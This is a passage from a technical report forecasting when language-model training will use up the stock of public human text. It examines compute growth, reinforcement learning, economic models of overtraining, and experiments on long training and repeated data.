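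The paper's central estimate of 2024 was earlier than its own figures imply. The paper put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words and the largest dataset in October 2022 at 2 trillion, with datasets doubling every 15.8 months. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach 9 trillion words in August 2025, about a year after the published median but still within the interval.

The 2022 paper also forecast when training would use up low-quality text, meaning ordinary writing by internet users. The median date was 2032 on the historical projection and 2040 on the compute-based one. The group treated this text separately because developers at the time relied on books, scientific papers, news and selected web pages, and the group knew of no research on how well large amounts of ordinary text could replace them.

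Research in 2023 found that filtered web text was good enough for training and that developers could use it more than once. Together, these findings made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times as large. At 0.38 OOM a year, datasets take 2.6 to 3.7 years to grow by that much, which moves a date of mid-2024 to between early 2027 and early 2028. If the group had not also revised the growth rate from a doubling every 15.8 months, or 0.23 OOM a year, the delay would have been 4.4 to 6.1 years.

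The 2022 projection of demand was fairly accurate. The group expected the largest datasets to reach about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Llama 3 had exceeded that by April of that year. But the group wrongly assumed that suitable text would run out at that point.

Later work supports the change of mind about filtering. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) combined public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in the text collections had the same effect as 12.0 times more computation, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in model design. The newer collections came from broader crawls as well as better filters, so filtering does not explain the whole gain. A compute-optimal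 run of that size also needs only about 6 billion tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about a run that needs hundreds of trillions.

### How fast training computation grows now

Computation has grown faster than the 2022 study projected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Under the compute-optimal rule, fivefold growth in computation means that datasets grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year, which is close to the historical rate of 2.4.

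The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2022 study's median projection for 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵, and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10²⁶. If training compute grows 5 times a year, developers would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's compute, 2.9 years after Grok 4's release, or by about May 2028. At 4 times a year, they would reach it in late 2028, and at 6 times, in early 2028. With these newer figures, the compute-based crossing moves from 2030 to 2028, and the two projections agree.

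The current rate is somewhat uncertain. If the largest training run had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs, or they may have put more of their computing power into other things.

Growth in training compute could also slow if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped lengthening, compute growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6.

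The supply of chips is a tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. The leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computation quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production would be hard to accelerate.

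A slowdown of this kind would delay the median date only slightly. If the largest run grew fivefold a year until mid-2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2029. That is less than a year later than without the slowdown, because most of the growth would already have happened. The delay would be longer if the stock were larger. An effective stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of the published range, corresponds to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers would reach that in mid-2029 at the current growth rate, but around the end of 2030 with the slowdown.

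### Computation that uses no new text

These calculations treat all training computation as pretraining. That was a fair approximation when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast, but it is now a poor one because developers also devote a lot of computation to reinforcement learning. In this later stage, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model itself writes nearly all the text used in this stage, so a developer can increase this kind of training many times over with almost no additional public human text.

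OpenAI is the clearest example. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its improvements came from reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining. At the historical rate, the largest dataset would have grown 3.7-fold in that time.

The gains were still large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses figures published by the companies to compare GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Pretraining loss does not reflect such gains because it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A developer can therefore make a much better product without enlarging the dataset, which weakens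 one of the main reasons for using more text.

The shift may have been fairly general. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes little growth in pretraining after GPT-4, except for GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much and which OpenAI soon retired. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports second-hand that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 is one specialised product, though, and nobody outside the companies knows the split for the largest models. Epoch AI describes the public data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin.

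The compute-based formula can take this into account. If pretraining receives a share s of the total computation, then

D = √(20sC/6)

For Grok 4, the original formula gives a dataset of 41 trillion tokens. If half of the model's training computation went to reinforcement learning, the figure falls to 29 trillion. Both figures are calculated from the formula and are not reports of how much data xAI used.

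A drop in pretraining's share of total computation delays full use modestly if the share then stays constant. If total computation keeps growing fivefold each year, a drop to a half delays full use by about five months, and a drop to a tenth delays it by 1.4 years. In both cases, datasets grow at the old rate after the drop.

The effect is much larger if pretraining's share of computation keeps falling. If total computation grows fivefold each year while pretraining's share halves, pretraining computation grows 2.5-fold a year and datasets grow only 1.6-fold. If developers put all the growth into reinforcement learning, datasets stop growing and training never uses all public human text. Developers would find it hard to keep cutting pretraining's share for long without leaving it too little computation, so the most plausible outcome is a delay followed by renewed growth. The length of the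 delay depends on whether pretraining or reinforcement learning improves models more per dollar.

Total spending is an even less reliable guide to dataset size. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development computation at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments and models the companies never release. Anthropic's largest pretraining run could therefore have grown by more or less than its spending, which grew fourfold.

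There are signs that pretraining is advancing again. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has fixed the problems that had held its pretraining back. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured this loss on code from its own codebase, which is a narrow test. More text could have produced the improvement, but so could larger models, better-chosen data or more efficient training methods. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many tokens OpenAI used, and the company does not publish that number.

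## Economic models of how far developers should overtrain

The compute-based projection assumes that a developer wants the best model its training budget can buy. But a company that sells access to a model also has to run it, sometimes for many more tokens than it was trained on. Researchers have modeled how far such a company should overtrain, and their answers range from not at all to a factor of more than 100, mostly because they disagree about how well extra text can make up for a smaller model.

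### The cheapest way to reach a given quality

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, consider a developer who has already decided how good the model must be. The developer expects customers to use I tokens over the model's lifetime, counting both the prompts the model reads and the answers it writes. Training takes 6ND FLOP and serving takes 2N per token, so the developer wants the N and D that reach the chosen loss with the smallest total:

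6ND + 2NI

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* opens with the example of a developer who plans to train a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Serving them would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, and it would need only 2.8 × 10²² FLOP to serve the same tokens. Its longer training run takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, so the developer saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP overall, or 17% of the total for training and serving.

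The best choice follows from a small change to the balance condition for compute-optimal training. Cutting N by one per cent cuts the whole bill by one per cent, while adding one per cent to D raises only the training part. Let M be the total computation divided by the training computation, which works out as 1 + I/(3D). The cheapest model then satisfies

a·A/Nᵃ = M·b·B/Dᵇ

and its overtraining factor is

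k = M^(2/(a+b))

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the exponent 2/(a+b) is about 2.8. A model that serves as many tokens as it trained on should then have k = 2.2. If it serves three times as many, serving uses half of all the computation and k rises to 7. If it serves ten times as many, k is about 61.

The table shows the cheapest model to train and run that matches Chinchilla's loss, calculated with the same constants. The last column compares its total cost with that of the compute-optimal model in the first row.

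| Tokens served | Parameters N | Dataset D | Tokens per parameter | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | – |
| 1 trillion | 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 109 | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 620 | 61% |

If the developer serves 10 trillion tokens, the smaller model takes 32% more computation to train and 53% less to run than the compute-optimal model. At 100 trillion tokens, the smaller model needs almost ten times as much training text as the compute-optimal one. The square-root rule, which applies when training computation is constant, would give a factor of only about six. The factor is larger here because the smaller model needs more training computation, and therefore more text, to reach the same quality.

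Better models must serve more tokens to justify overtraining, because they are trained on more data even without overtraining. Sardana and colleagues find that serving 100 billion tokens is enough to justify shrinking a 7-billion-parameter model to 6 billion parameters and training it on 1.18 times the data. For a model of 30-billion-parameter quality, serving 10 trillion tokens justifies cutting it to 13.6 billion parameters and training it on 2.84 times the data. These data multiples are relative to a baseline above 20 tokens per parameter, because Sardana and colleagues use the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues.

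Counting FLOP understates the cost of serving a model. Chips typically reach 40% to 60% of their peak speed during training. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of peak speed for training and reading prompts, but only 1% for generating answers. They also assume that the developer can store the finished model's parameters at lower precision and run it on cheaper chips, which partly offsets the added cost.

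At these prices, fairly light use justifies heavy overtraining. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model while answering 1.5 billion requests, or about 430 billion tokens, the cheapest choice is a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 3.35 trillion tokens, or 209 tokens per parameter. This cuts costs by 17%. To match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model while serving 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal design takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative but costs 36% more. The formula for k still applies if M is a ratio of dollars instead of FLOP.

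The 1% figure probably exaggerates the effect for a popular service, because it is a low-end figure for chips that handle few requests at once, and a busy service can process many together. The calculation also requires the developer to predict demand before training, and it assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same demand, although customers may prefer the smaller one because it answers faster. For the models that Sardana and colleagues trained, the formula overstated how much extra text helps at very high ratios, so the bottom row of the table is the least reliable.

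Most importantly for the forecast, the cost model assumes that developers can get as much text as they want. It therefore estimates how much text they would use if supply were unlimited, and cannot be used to predict how they would behave as the stock ran short.

### Letting demand depend on quality and price

A developer doesn't simply receive a fixed number of requests. A better model attracts more customers, and so does a cheaper one. Villalobos and colleagues built a profit model that includes both effects. The developer chooses N, D and a price per token, P, to maximise

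I(P − 2N) − 6ND

subject to a fixed budget for training and serving together,

6ND + 2NI = C₀

and to customers' demand for tokens,

I = I₀·L⁻ʳ·P⁻ʰ

L is the reducible loss, and I₀ sets the size of the market. P is in the same units as computation, so each token sold earns P and costs 2N.

The parameter r describes how strongly customers respond to quality. When the loss falls by 1%, demand rises by about r%. With r = 7, a 10% lower loss roughly doubles the number of tokens sold at the same price. The parameter h describes how strongly customers respond to price. With h = 2, halving the price quadruples the number of tokens sold and doubles revenue. With h = 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price.

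Villalobos and colleagues take r to be at least 7 because they want profit to rise with training computation, C. The loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so demand at a given price grows as C^(0.15r). For demand to grow at least as fast as the training bill, r has to exceed 1/0.15, or about 7. This calculation omits the higher running costs of the larger models that larger training runs produce. With h = 2 and the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, r would need to be about 8.5 for operating income to keep pace with the training bill.

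They set h above 1 on the grounds that people spend less in total on most goods when the price rises. This is a stronger claim than the usual one, that people buy less of a good when its price rises. But h does have to be above 1 for a seller that can set its own price, because otherwise the seller could always earn more by raising the price and serving fewer tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues tried three combinations of r and h, none based on sales data, and reported the best policy for each. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy is very close to compute-optimal. With r = 7 and h = 2, it is to overtrain about fivefold. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the best amount of overtraining increases with training computation and reaches about 100-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This last case is the basis for the statement in their online summary that it might make sense to overtrain by up to 100 times.

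### Solving the profit model

The problem has a simple solution, and it does not match two of the three published results.

The developer spends the whole budget C₀ whatever it chooses, so profit equals revenue minus a constant, and the developer only needs to maximise revenue, IP. To sell I tokens, it has to set the price at which customers want exactly that many. Substituting that price gives

IP = (I₀·L⁻ʳ·I^(h−1))^(1/h)

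If training takes C FLOP, the remaining budget can serve I = (C₀ − C)/(2N) tokens. For any fixed C, revenue is therefore highest when the developer minimises

r·ln L + (h−1)·ln N

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on r and h only through x = (h−1)/r. A developer should keep shrinking the model as long as each one per cent cut in N raises the loss by less than x per cent. Using the loss formula, and holding 6ND constant, this gives

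k = [a(b+x) / (b(a−x))]^(2/(a+b))

The expression in square brackets equals M, the ratio of total to training computation in the cost problem. The two models agree because a profit-maximising developer also minimises the cost of producing its chosen quality and number of tokens. The formula for k would be the same without the fixed budget, because the developer would then charge a constant multiple of the running cost, h/(h−1) times 2N, and face the same choice between loss and model size.

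The next table uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

| r | h | x | Published k | k from the printed equations | Share of budget spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.014 | close to 1 | 1.25 | 92% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.143 | about 5 | 11 | 42% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.140 | about 100, rising | 10.5 | 43% |

The near-optimal case is valid. With h = 1.1, lowering prices adds very little revenue, so the developer puts nearly everything into quality and sells relatively few tokens at a high price.

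The other two cases have almost the same x, so the printed equations give them almost the same overtraining factor. The case with a published factor of 100 even comes out slightly lower than the other. Villalobos and colleagues write that higher values of r and h both favour overtraining, but in their equations only a higher h does. A higher r means customers care more about quality, which gives the developer more reason to protect it and moves the best ratio back towards compute-optimal.

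Different constants could account for part of the gap. Villalobos and colleagues state that they used the revised constants, but their argument about r uses an exponent of 0.15, which matches the original constants; the revised ones give 0.18. With the original constants, a fixed baseline of 20 tokens per parameter, r = 10 and h = 2.4, the factor is roughly 90 to 150 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how the exponents are rounded. It rises with computation, as the published factor does, whereas with the revised constants it barely changes.

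But the original constants give about the same result for r = 7 and h = 2, where the published factor is 5. No choice of constants can reproduce the published order of the two cases, because k always increases with x. The code that produced the published curves may solve a slightly different problem from the one in print, or the text may list the wrong parameter values.

Overtraining factors of 5 and 100 still work as scenarios for the forecast, but the stated values of r and h do not support them. With the revised constants and r = 7, fivefold overtraining requires h of about 1.7, and hundredfold overtraining requires h of about 2.7. With r = 10, hundredfold overtraining requires h of about 3.4. The developer would use 56% of its computing budget for training in the fivefold case and 19% in the hundredfold case. These shares are easier to judge than r and h, since a company knows how it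 divides its computing budget but can only guess how demand would respond to a slightly lower loss.

The result is also very sensitive at the high end, because k grows without limit as x approaches a. With r = 7, this happens when h reaches about 3.4, and beyond that point the equations imply that the developer should make the model as small as possible. Real customers would stop buying long before the model became that small. A demand curve with constant r and h is a reasonable approximation for small changes in quality and price, but a model overtrained by a factor of 100 is far from the compute-optimal starting point.

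### More serving can mean more text

In these models, using a larger share of computation for serving raises the demand for text, even though it leaves less for training. The best model size shrinks so much that the smaller training run can process more tokens. For example, a developer might have 10²⁶ FLOP to use over a model's lifetime. If all of it goes to training, the best dataset has 18 trillion tokens. If half goes to serving, the training run has only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the best k is 7 and the dataset grows to 34 trillion tokens. If four fifths goes to serving, the best k is about 90 and the dataset grows to 78 trillion tokens.

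Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. The computation it needs per token is also proportional to N, because the model must generate each attempt and then learn from it. When developers move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep k constant, they use less text. If they also shrink the model to reduce the computation per attempt, they could use more. This depends on a small, heavily trained model learning as well from reinforcement as a larger one with the same pretraining loss, which is an assumption in the computation formulas rather than a result.

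None of these figures include the cost of gathering text, which Villalobos and colleagues leave out to keep the model simple. They plot their policies against limits of 100 trillion tokens and 10²⁷ FLOP to see which runs out first. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a compute-optimal run needs 58 trillion tokens, so compute is the limit. If k is above 3, the run needs more than 100 trillion tokens, so text is the limit. The developer would then have to use a lower k than the one that maximizes profit in the model. If text became more expensive, as developers began to pay publishers or search harder for usable pages, they would have to lower k even before reaching that limit.

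### When parameters and data cannot replace each other

In Hao and Merrill's model, by contrast, the cost of serving does not change the ratio of tokens to parameters, however many customers there are.

Each of their customers has a minimum quality, below which the model is of no use to them. As quality rises, more customers will pay, and the developer can charge more per token. The developer pays for the same 6ND of training and 2N per token served, and divides this by E, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, to get its cost in dollars. The important difference is in how they define quality. In the notation used here, with α and β as exponents and c₁ and c₂ as constants, it is

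q = min(c₁·N^α, c₂·D^β)

Quality equals the smaller of the two terms, one for parameters and one for data, so increasing only the larger term does not improve quality.

Their Lemma 2 follows directly. A developer that has trained on more text than the model has the capacity to use could drop the extra text, keep the same quality and revenue, and pay less for training. If the model has more parameters than its data can support, the developer could remove the extra ones and save on both training and serving. The most profitable model therefore always makes the two terms equal, and when α and β are the same, D/N is constant. High serving costs lead the developer to shrink N and D together and sell a worse model. Under these assumptions, k is always 1.

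Hao and Merrill then ask what happens when the supply of text is fixed at D tokens and the developer uses all of it. The dataset determines the model size, and with equal exponents the most profitable training expenditure is proportional to

D²/E

If the amount of text doubled, the best training expenditure would quadruple, because the model would double in size along with the dataset. Better hardware would lower it, because training the right model for the available data would cost less. Hao and Merrill use an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation each year. At that rate, the best expenditure would fall by 27% a year with a fixed stock of text, or by about 12% a year if the stock grew by 10% a year, the top of the forecast's range. More data-efficient training methods would raise the best expenditure, because the same text could then support a larger model.

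While text is still plentiful, their model implies that training computation should grow by at most about 4.1 times a year, if each further gain in quality wins fewer new customers at the rate they consider a reasonable default. The actual rate is about 5. Under their most generous assumption, that demand rises in direct proportion to quality, the limit is 7.6. Developers may therefore be increasing training computation faster than is profitable, or they may expect quality to be worth more than the default implies. Growth of 4.1 rather than 5 would change the forecast only slightly, since compute-optimal datasets would grow 2.0 times a year instead of 2.2.

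Hao and Merrill also assume that the developer has no competitors. They note that competition could change the results, but don't work out how. In the profit model's terms, customers who can switch easily respond more strongly to price, which raises h, and to quality, which raises r. Overtraining depends on (h−1)/r, so competition could increase or reduce it. Competition on price between models of similar quality would favour smaller models, while competition to build the best model would favour compute-optimal ones.

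### How easily text replaces parameters

The disagreement about overtraining is over the value of the elasticity of substitution, σ. In economics, σ measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another while keeping output the same. Here it is the percentage change in D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter, when the value of an extra parameter rises by one per cent relative to that of an extra token, at constant quality. If σ is zero, parameters and tokens only work in a fixed ratio, as in Hao and Merrill's quality formula.

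Hao and Merrill calculate that, for the Chinchilla loss formula, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and data is σ = 1/(1+α) when the two exponents are equal. Using the average of the original exponents, they get about 0.76. They call parameters and data complements because σ is below 1, and they regard the fixed-ratio formula as a reasonable approximation.

That may be true for their main question, how fast a developer should scale up everything at once. It is a poor approximation for the question of overtraining. With equal exponents, the cheapest ratio of tokens to parameters follows

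k = M^(σ/(1−σ))

so the effect of serving costs grows quickly as σ approaches 1. Suppose that half of all computation goes to serving, which makes M equal to 2:

| Elasticity σ | Best overtraining factor k |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed ratio) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.74 (constants of Besiroglu and colleagues) | 7 |
| 0.76 (original Chinchilla exponents) | 9 |

The exponent σ/(1−σ) is large because training cost is N multiplied by D. As N falls, each extra token costs less to train on, so the developer adds even more tokens.

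Newer measurements suggest even easier substitution between parameters and training tokens. Hao and Merrill list fits from 2026 for three families of models, with exponents between 0.18 and 0.25. With exponents this low, the loss changes only slowly as a developer moves away from the compute-optimal ratio, and the best k at M = 2 is between 20 and 29. Each k is a multiple of the compute-optimal ratio in its own fit, which may not be 20 tokens per parameter. So even if a developer knew exactly how many tokens its customers would use, uncertainty about the scaling law would leave a wide range for k.

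### Models that make several attempts

The cost and profit models assume that a language model answers each question once. Developers can also use extra computation when the model answers, for example by having it make many attempts. A small model can make more attempts than a large one for the same price, which gives developers another reason to overtrain.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose model size (N), training tokens (D) and the number of attempts (m) together, an approach they call Train-to-Test scaling. The developer has one compute budget for training, 6ND, and a separate one for answering, 2Nm per answer token. With the answering budget fixed, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts the developer can make.

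A question counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the question in m attempts is 1 − (1−p)ᵐ. At p = 5%, 27 attempts solve it 75% of the time.

Roberts and colleagues predict the best design in two ways. The first adds a third term to the Chinchilla formula, G/m^γ, which shrinks as the number of attempts, m, grows. Because m is inversely proportional to model size, N, this term further penalizes large models. The second predicts accuracy directly and accounts for some questions being much harder than others. Otherwise it would overestimate the value of repeated attempts, since a question the model has almost no chance of solving stays unsolved after dozens of tries.

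They fitted both versions to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and tested them on eight simple tasks. Both versions imply that developers should overtrain heavily, and the one that predicts accuracy gives higher ratios. To check that the formulas hold outside the usual range, they refitted them to 85 conventionally trained models and predicted the results of the overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

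The direct comparison is more persuasive than the fitted curves. Every model in it had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same budget for answering questions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of the questions, while the best conventionally trained model had 455 million and solved 27.3%. These budgets imply that the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter (a k of about 155), and made 27 attempts at each question. The large one trained on about 9 billion tokens, or roughly 21 per parameter, and made two attempts. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, but on some tasks both scores were close to zero, such as 0.14% and 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

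When Roberts and colleagues trained the models further on three of the tasks, the overtrained ones stayed ahead. On SciQ, another science test, one version of this extra training raised the best overtrained model's score from 1.2% to 66.8% and the best conventional model's from 0.22% to 57.6%. The recommended ratios of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed above the Chinchilla ratio. The fall is consistent with earlier research that found overtrained models harder to adapt through further training.

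The scoring method favours small models because it gives full credit if any one of many attempts is correct. This is realistic when a program can check the answers, as with computer code or formal proofs. A customer who asks for advice has no such check, and may find 27 answers, only one of them right, less useful than a single answer from a better model. The study also doesn't cover the use of extra computation for one long chain of reasoning, which is how many current models use it.

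The largest model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the training budget in the direct comparison was almost four million times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 3,100 tokens per parameter would require about 230 trillion tokens, more than three quarters of the forecast's central estimate of the effective stock. Roberts and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP and still find extreme overtraining, but they have not yet tested the recommendation on larger models.

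## Experiments on long training and repeated text

The economic models assume that a small model keeps improving as developers train it on more text, and the effective stock includes a multiplier of 2 to 5 for repeated passes. Researchers have tested both assumptions in controlled experiments, but nearly all of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A compute-optimal model would have about 20 trillion parameters by the time training is forecast to use the full stock.

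### Training on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Most of the training runs behind the Chinchilla formula used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so they provide little evidence about heavy overtraining. One researcher had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's performance, however much text it trained on. Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained each one in a single pass over web text and code, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

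As the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose, loss kept falling and the average score on a broad set of benchmark tasks kept rising. The experiments showed no sign of a size below which a model cannot catch up with larger ones. However, only the 150-million-parameter model was trained beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, reaching 10,000 after 1.5 trillion tokens. Fivefold overtraining, at 100 tokens per parameter, is therefore well inside the tested range, but the evidence for hundredfold overtraining, at 2,000, comes from a single very small model.

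At high ratios of tokens to parameters, the models improved more slowly than the usual formula predicts. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula first to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to all 47 runs. The first fit predicts that going from 150 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens will lower the loss by about 0.24, while the second predicts a drop of only 0.12. If half of all computation goes to serving, the cost model gives a best k of several hundred with the first fit and about 27 with the second. Even the second fit described the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs poorly.

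According to Sardana and colleagues, earlier work by Gadre and colleagues in 2024 covered about 100 models trained at ratios from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and loss followed reliable scaling laws across that range. The 47-model experiment mostly agrees, since loss fell at nearly the same rate with extra computation at every ratio from 20 to 500. The formula becomes inaccurate when researchers fit it to ordinary ratios and extend it to extreme ones.

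### Fine-tuning after very long training

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions or handles a particular task. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long pretraining can make fine-tuning less successful. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining always scored higher. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on several standard benchmarks.

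At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, a k of roughly 150. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same family showed no such decline after 3 trillion tokens, but it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter and might still have declined with longer training.

The saved copies came from a single run in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was still changing, and this could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let each finish its own learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models pretrained for longer lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At a lower rate, the models lost less but also learned less of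 the new task.

This is a reason to overtrain small models somewhat less than the cost model recommends, but it does not show that overtraining stops being worthwhile. Heavily overtrained models still performed better in the fine-tuning tests by Roberts and colleagues, and Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### How the best ratio varies

Every estimate of k depends on the compute-optimal ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also found that the original study had reported implausibly narrow margins of error for its constants. In their refit, the best ratio falls slowly as compute grows, from 18 at Chinchilla's budget to 16 at 10²⁶ FLOP and 14 at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the largest budget, a compute-optimal run would need about 16% less text than a fixed ratio of 20 implies.

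Newer fits differ far more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to models with up to a billion parameters. It used two versions of a web dataset, one much more heavily filtered, and two strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters towards zero during training and so limits how much it can memorise. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to models with up to 600 million parameters. The table gives the best ratio that each set of published constants implies at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

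| Fit | Training text | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla runs | 24 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb | 9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, heavily filtered | 9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | FineWeb | 3 |
| Qin and colleagues | Dolma 3 | 95 |

Heavier filtering barely changed the ratio, but changing one training setting cut it to a third. The figure of 95 is probably too high, because Qin and colleagues updated the parameters only about once every 2 million tokens. Their smallest datasets, of 30 million tokens, therefore allowed only about 14 updates, and runs that short would make extra text look unusually valuable.

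None of the newer fits is a good guide to large models. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the FineWeb fit with ordinary weight decay would put the optimum at about half a token per parameter, less than a third of GPT-3's ratio. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is still the best choice for the forecast because Hoffmann and colleagues tested it on much larger models.

All of these fits are for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. A model that uses a twentieth of its parameters on each token could have 20 training tokens for each of its parameters, but 400 for each active parameter. Its k would be 1 if all parameters are counted and 20 if only active ones are.

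### A law for the value of repeated text

The multiplier in the effective stock comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a filtered web dataset. Some runs used their text once and others used it hundreds of times.

Their law starts from a simple assumption, that each pass over a text teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If that fraction is δ, then U unique tokens with R extra passes are worth as much as D′ fresh tokens, where

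D′ = U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + … + (1−δ)^R·U

This is a geometric series. When δ is small, its sum is close to

D′ = U + U·R₀·(1 − e^(−R/R₀))

where R₀ = (1−δ)/δ. For a few passes, D′ is almost equal to the number of tokens seen. As the passes continue, D′ levels off at 1 + R₀ times the unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues then put D′ into the Chinchilla formula in place of D and chose the R₀ that best matched 182 of their runs.

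The value of R₀ depended on how they treated model size. In their preferred version, repeated text loses value and a model too large for its unique text gets less from its extra parameters, which gives an R₀ of 15.4. In a simpler version, only repeated text loses value, and R₀ is 2.9. The preferred version explains 78% of the variation between runs and the simpler one 74%, so the data do not clearly show which is better.

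| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text, R₀ = 15.4 | Worth in fresh text, R₀ = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times | 1.85 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times | 3.9 times |

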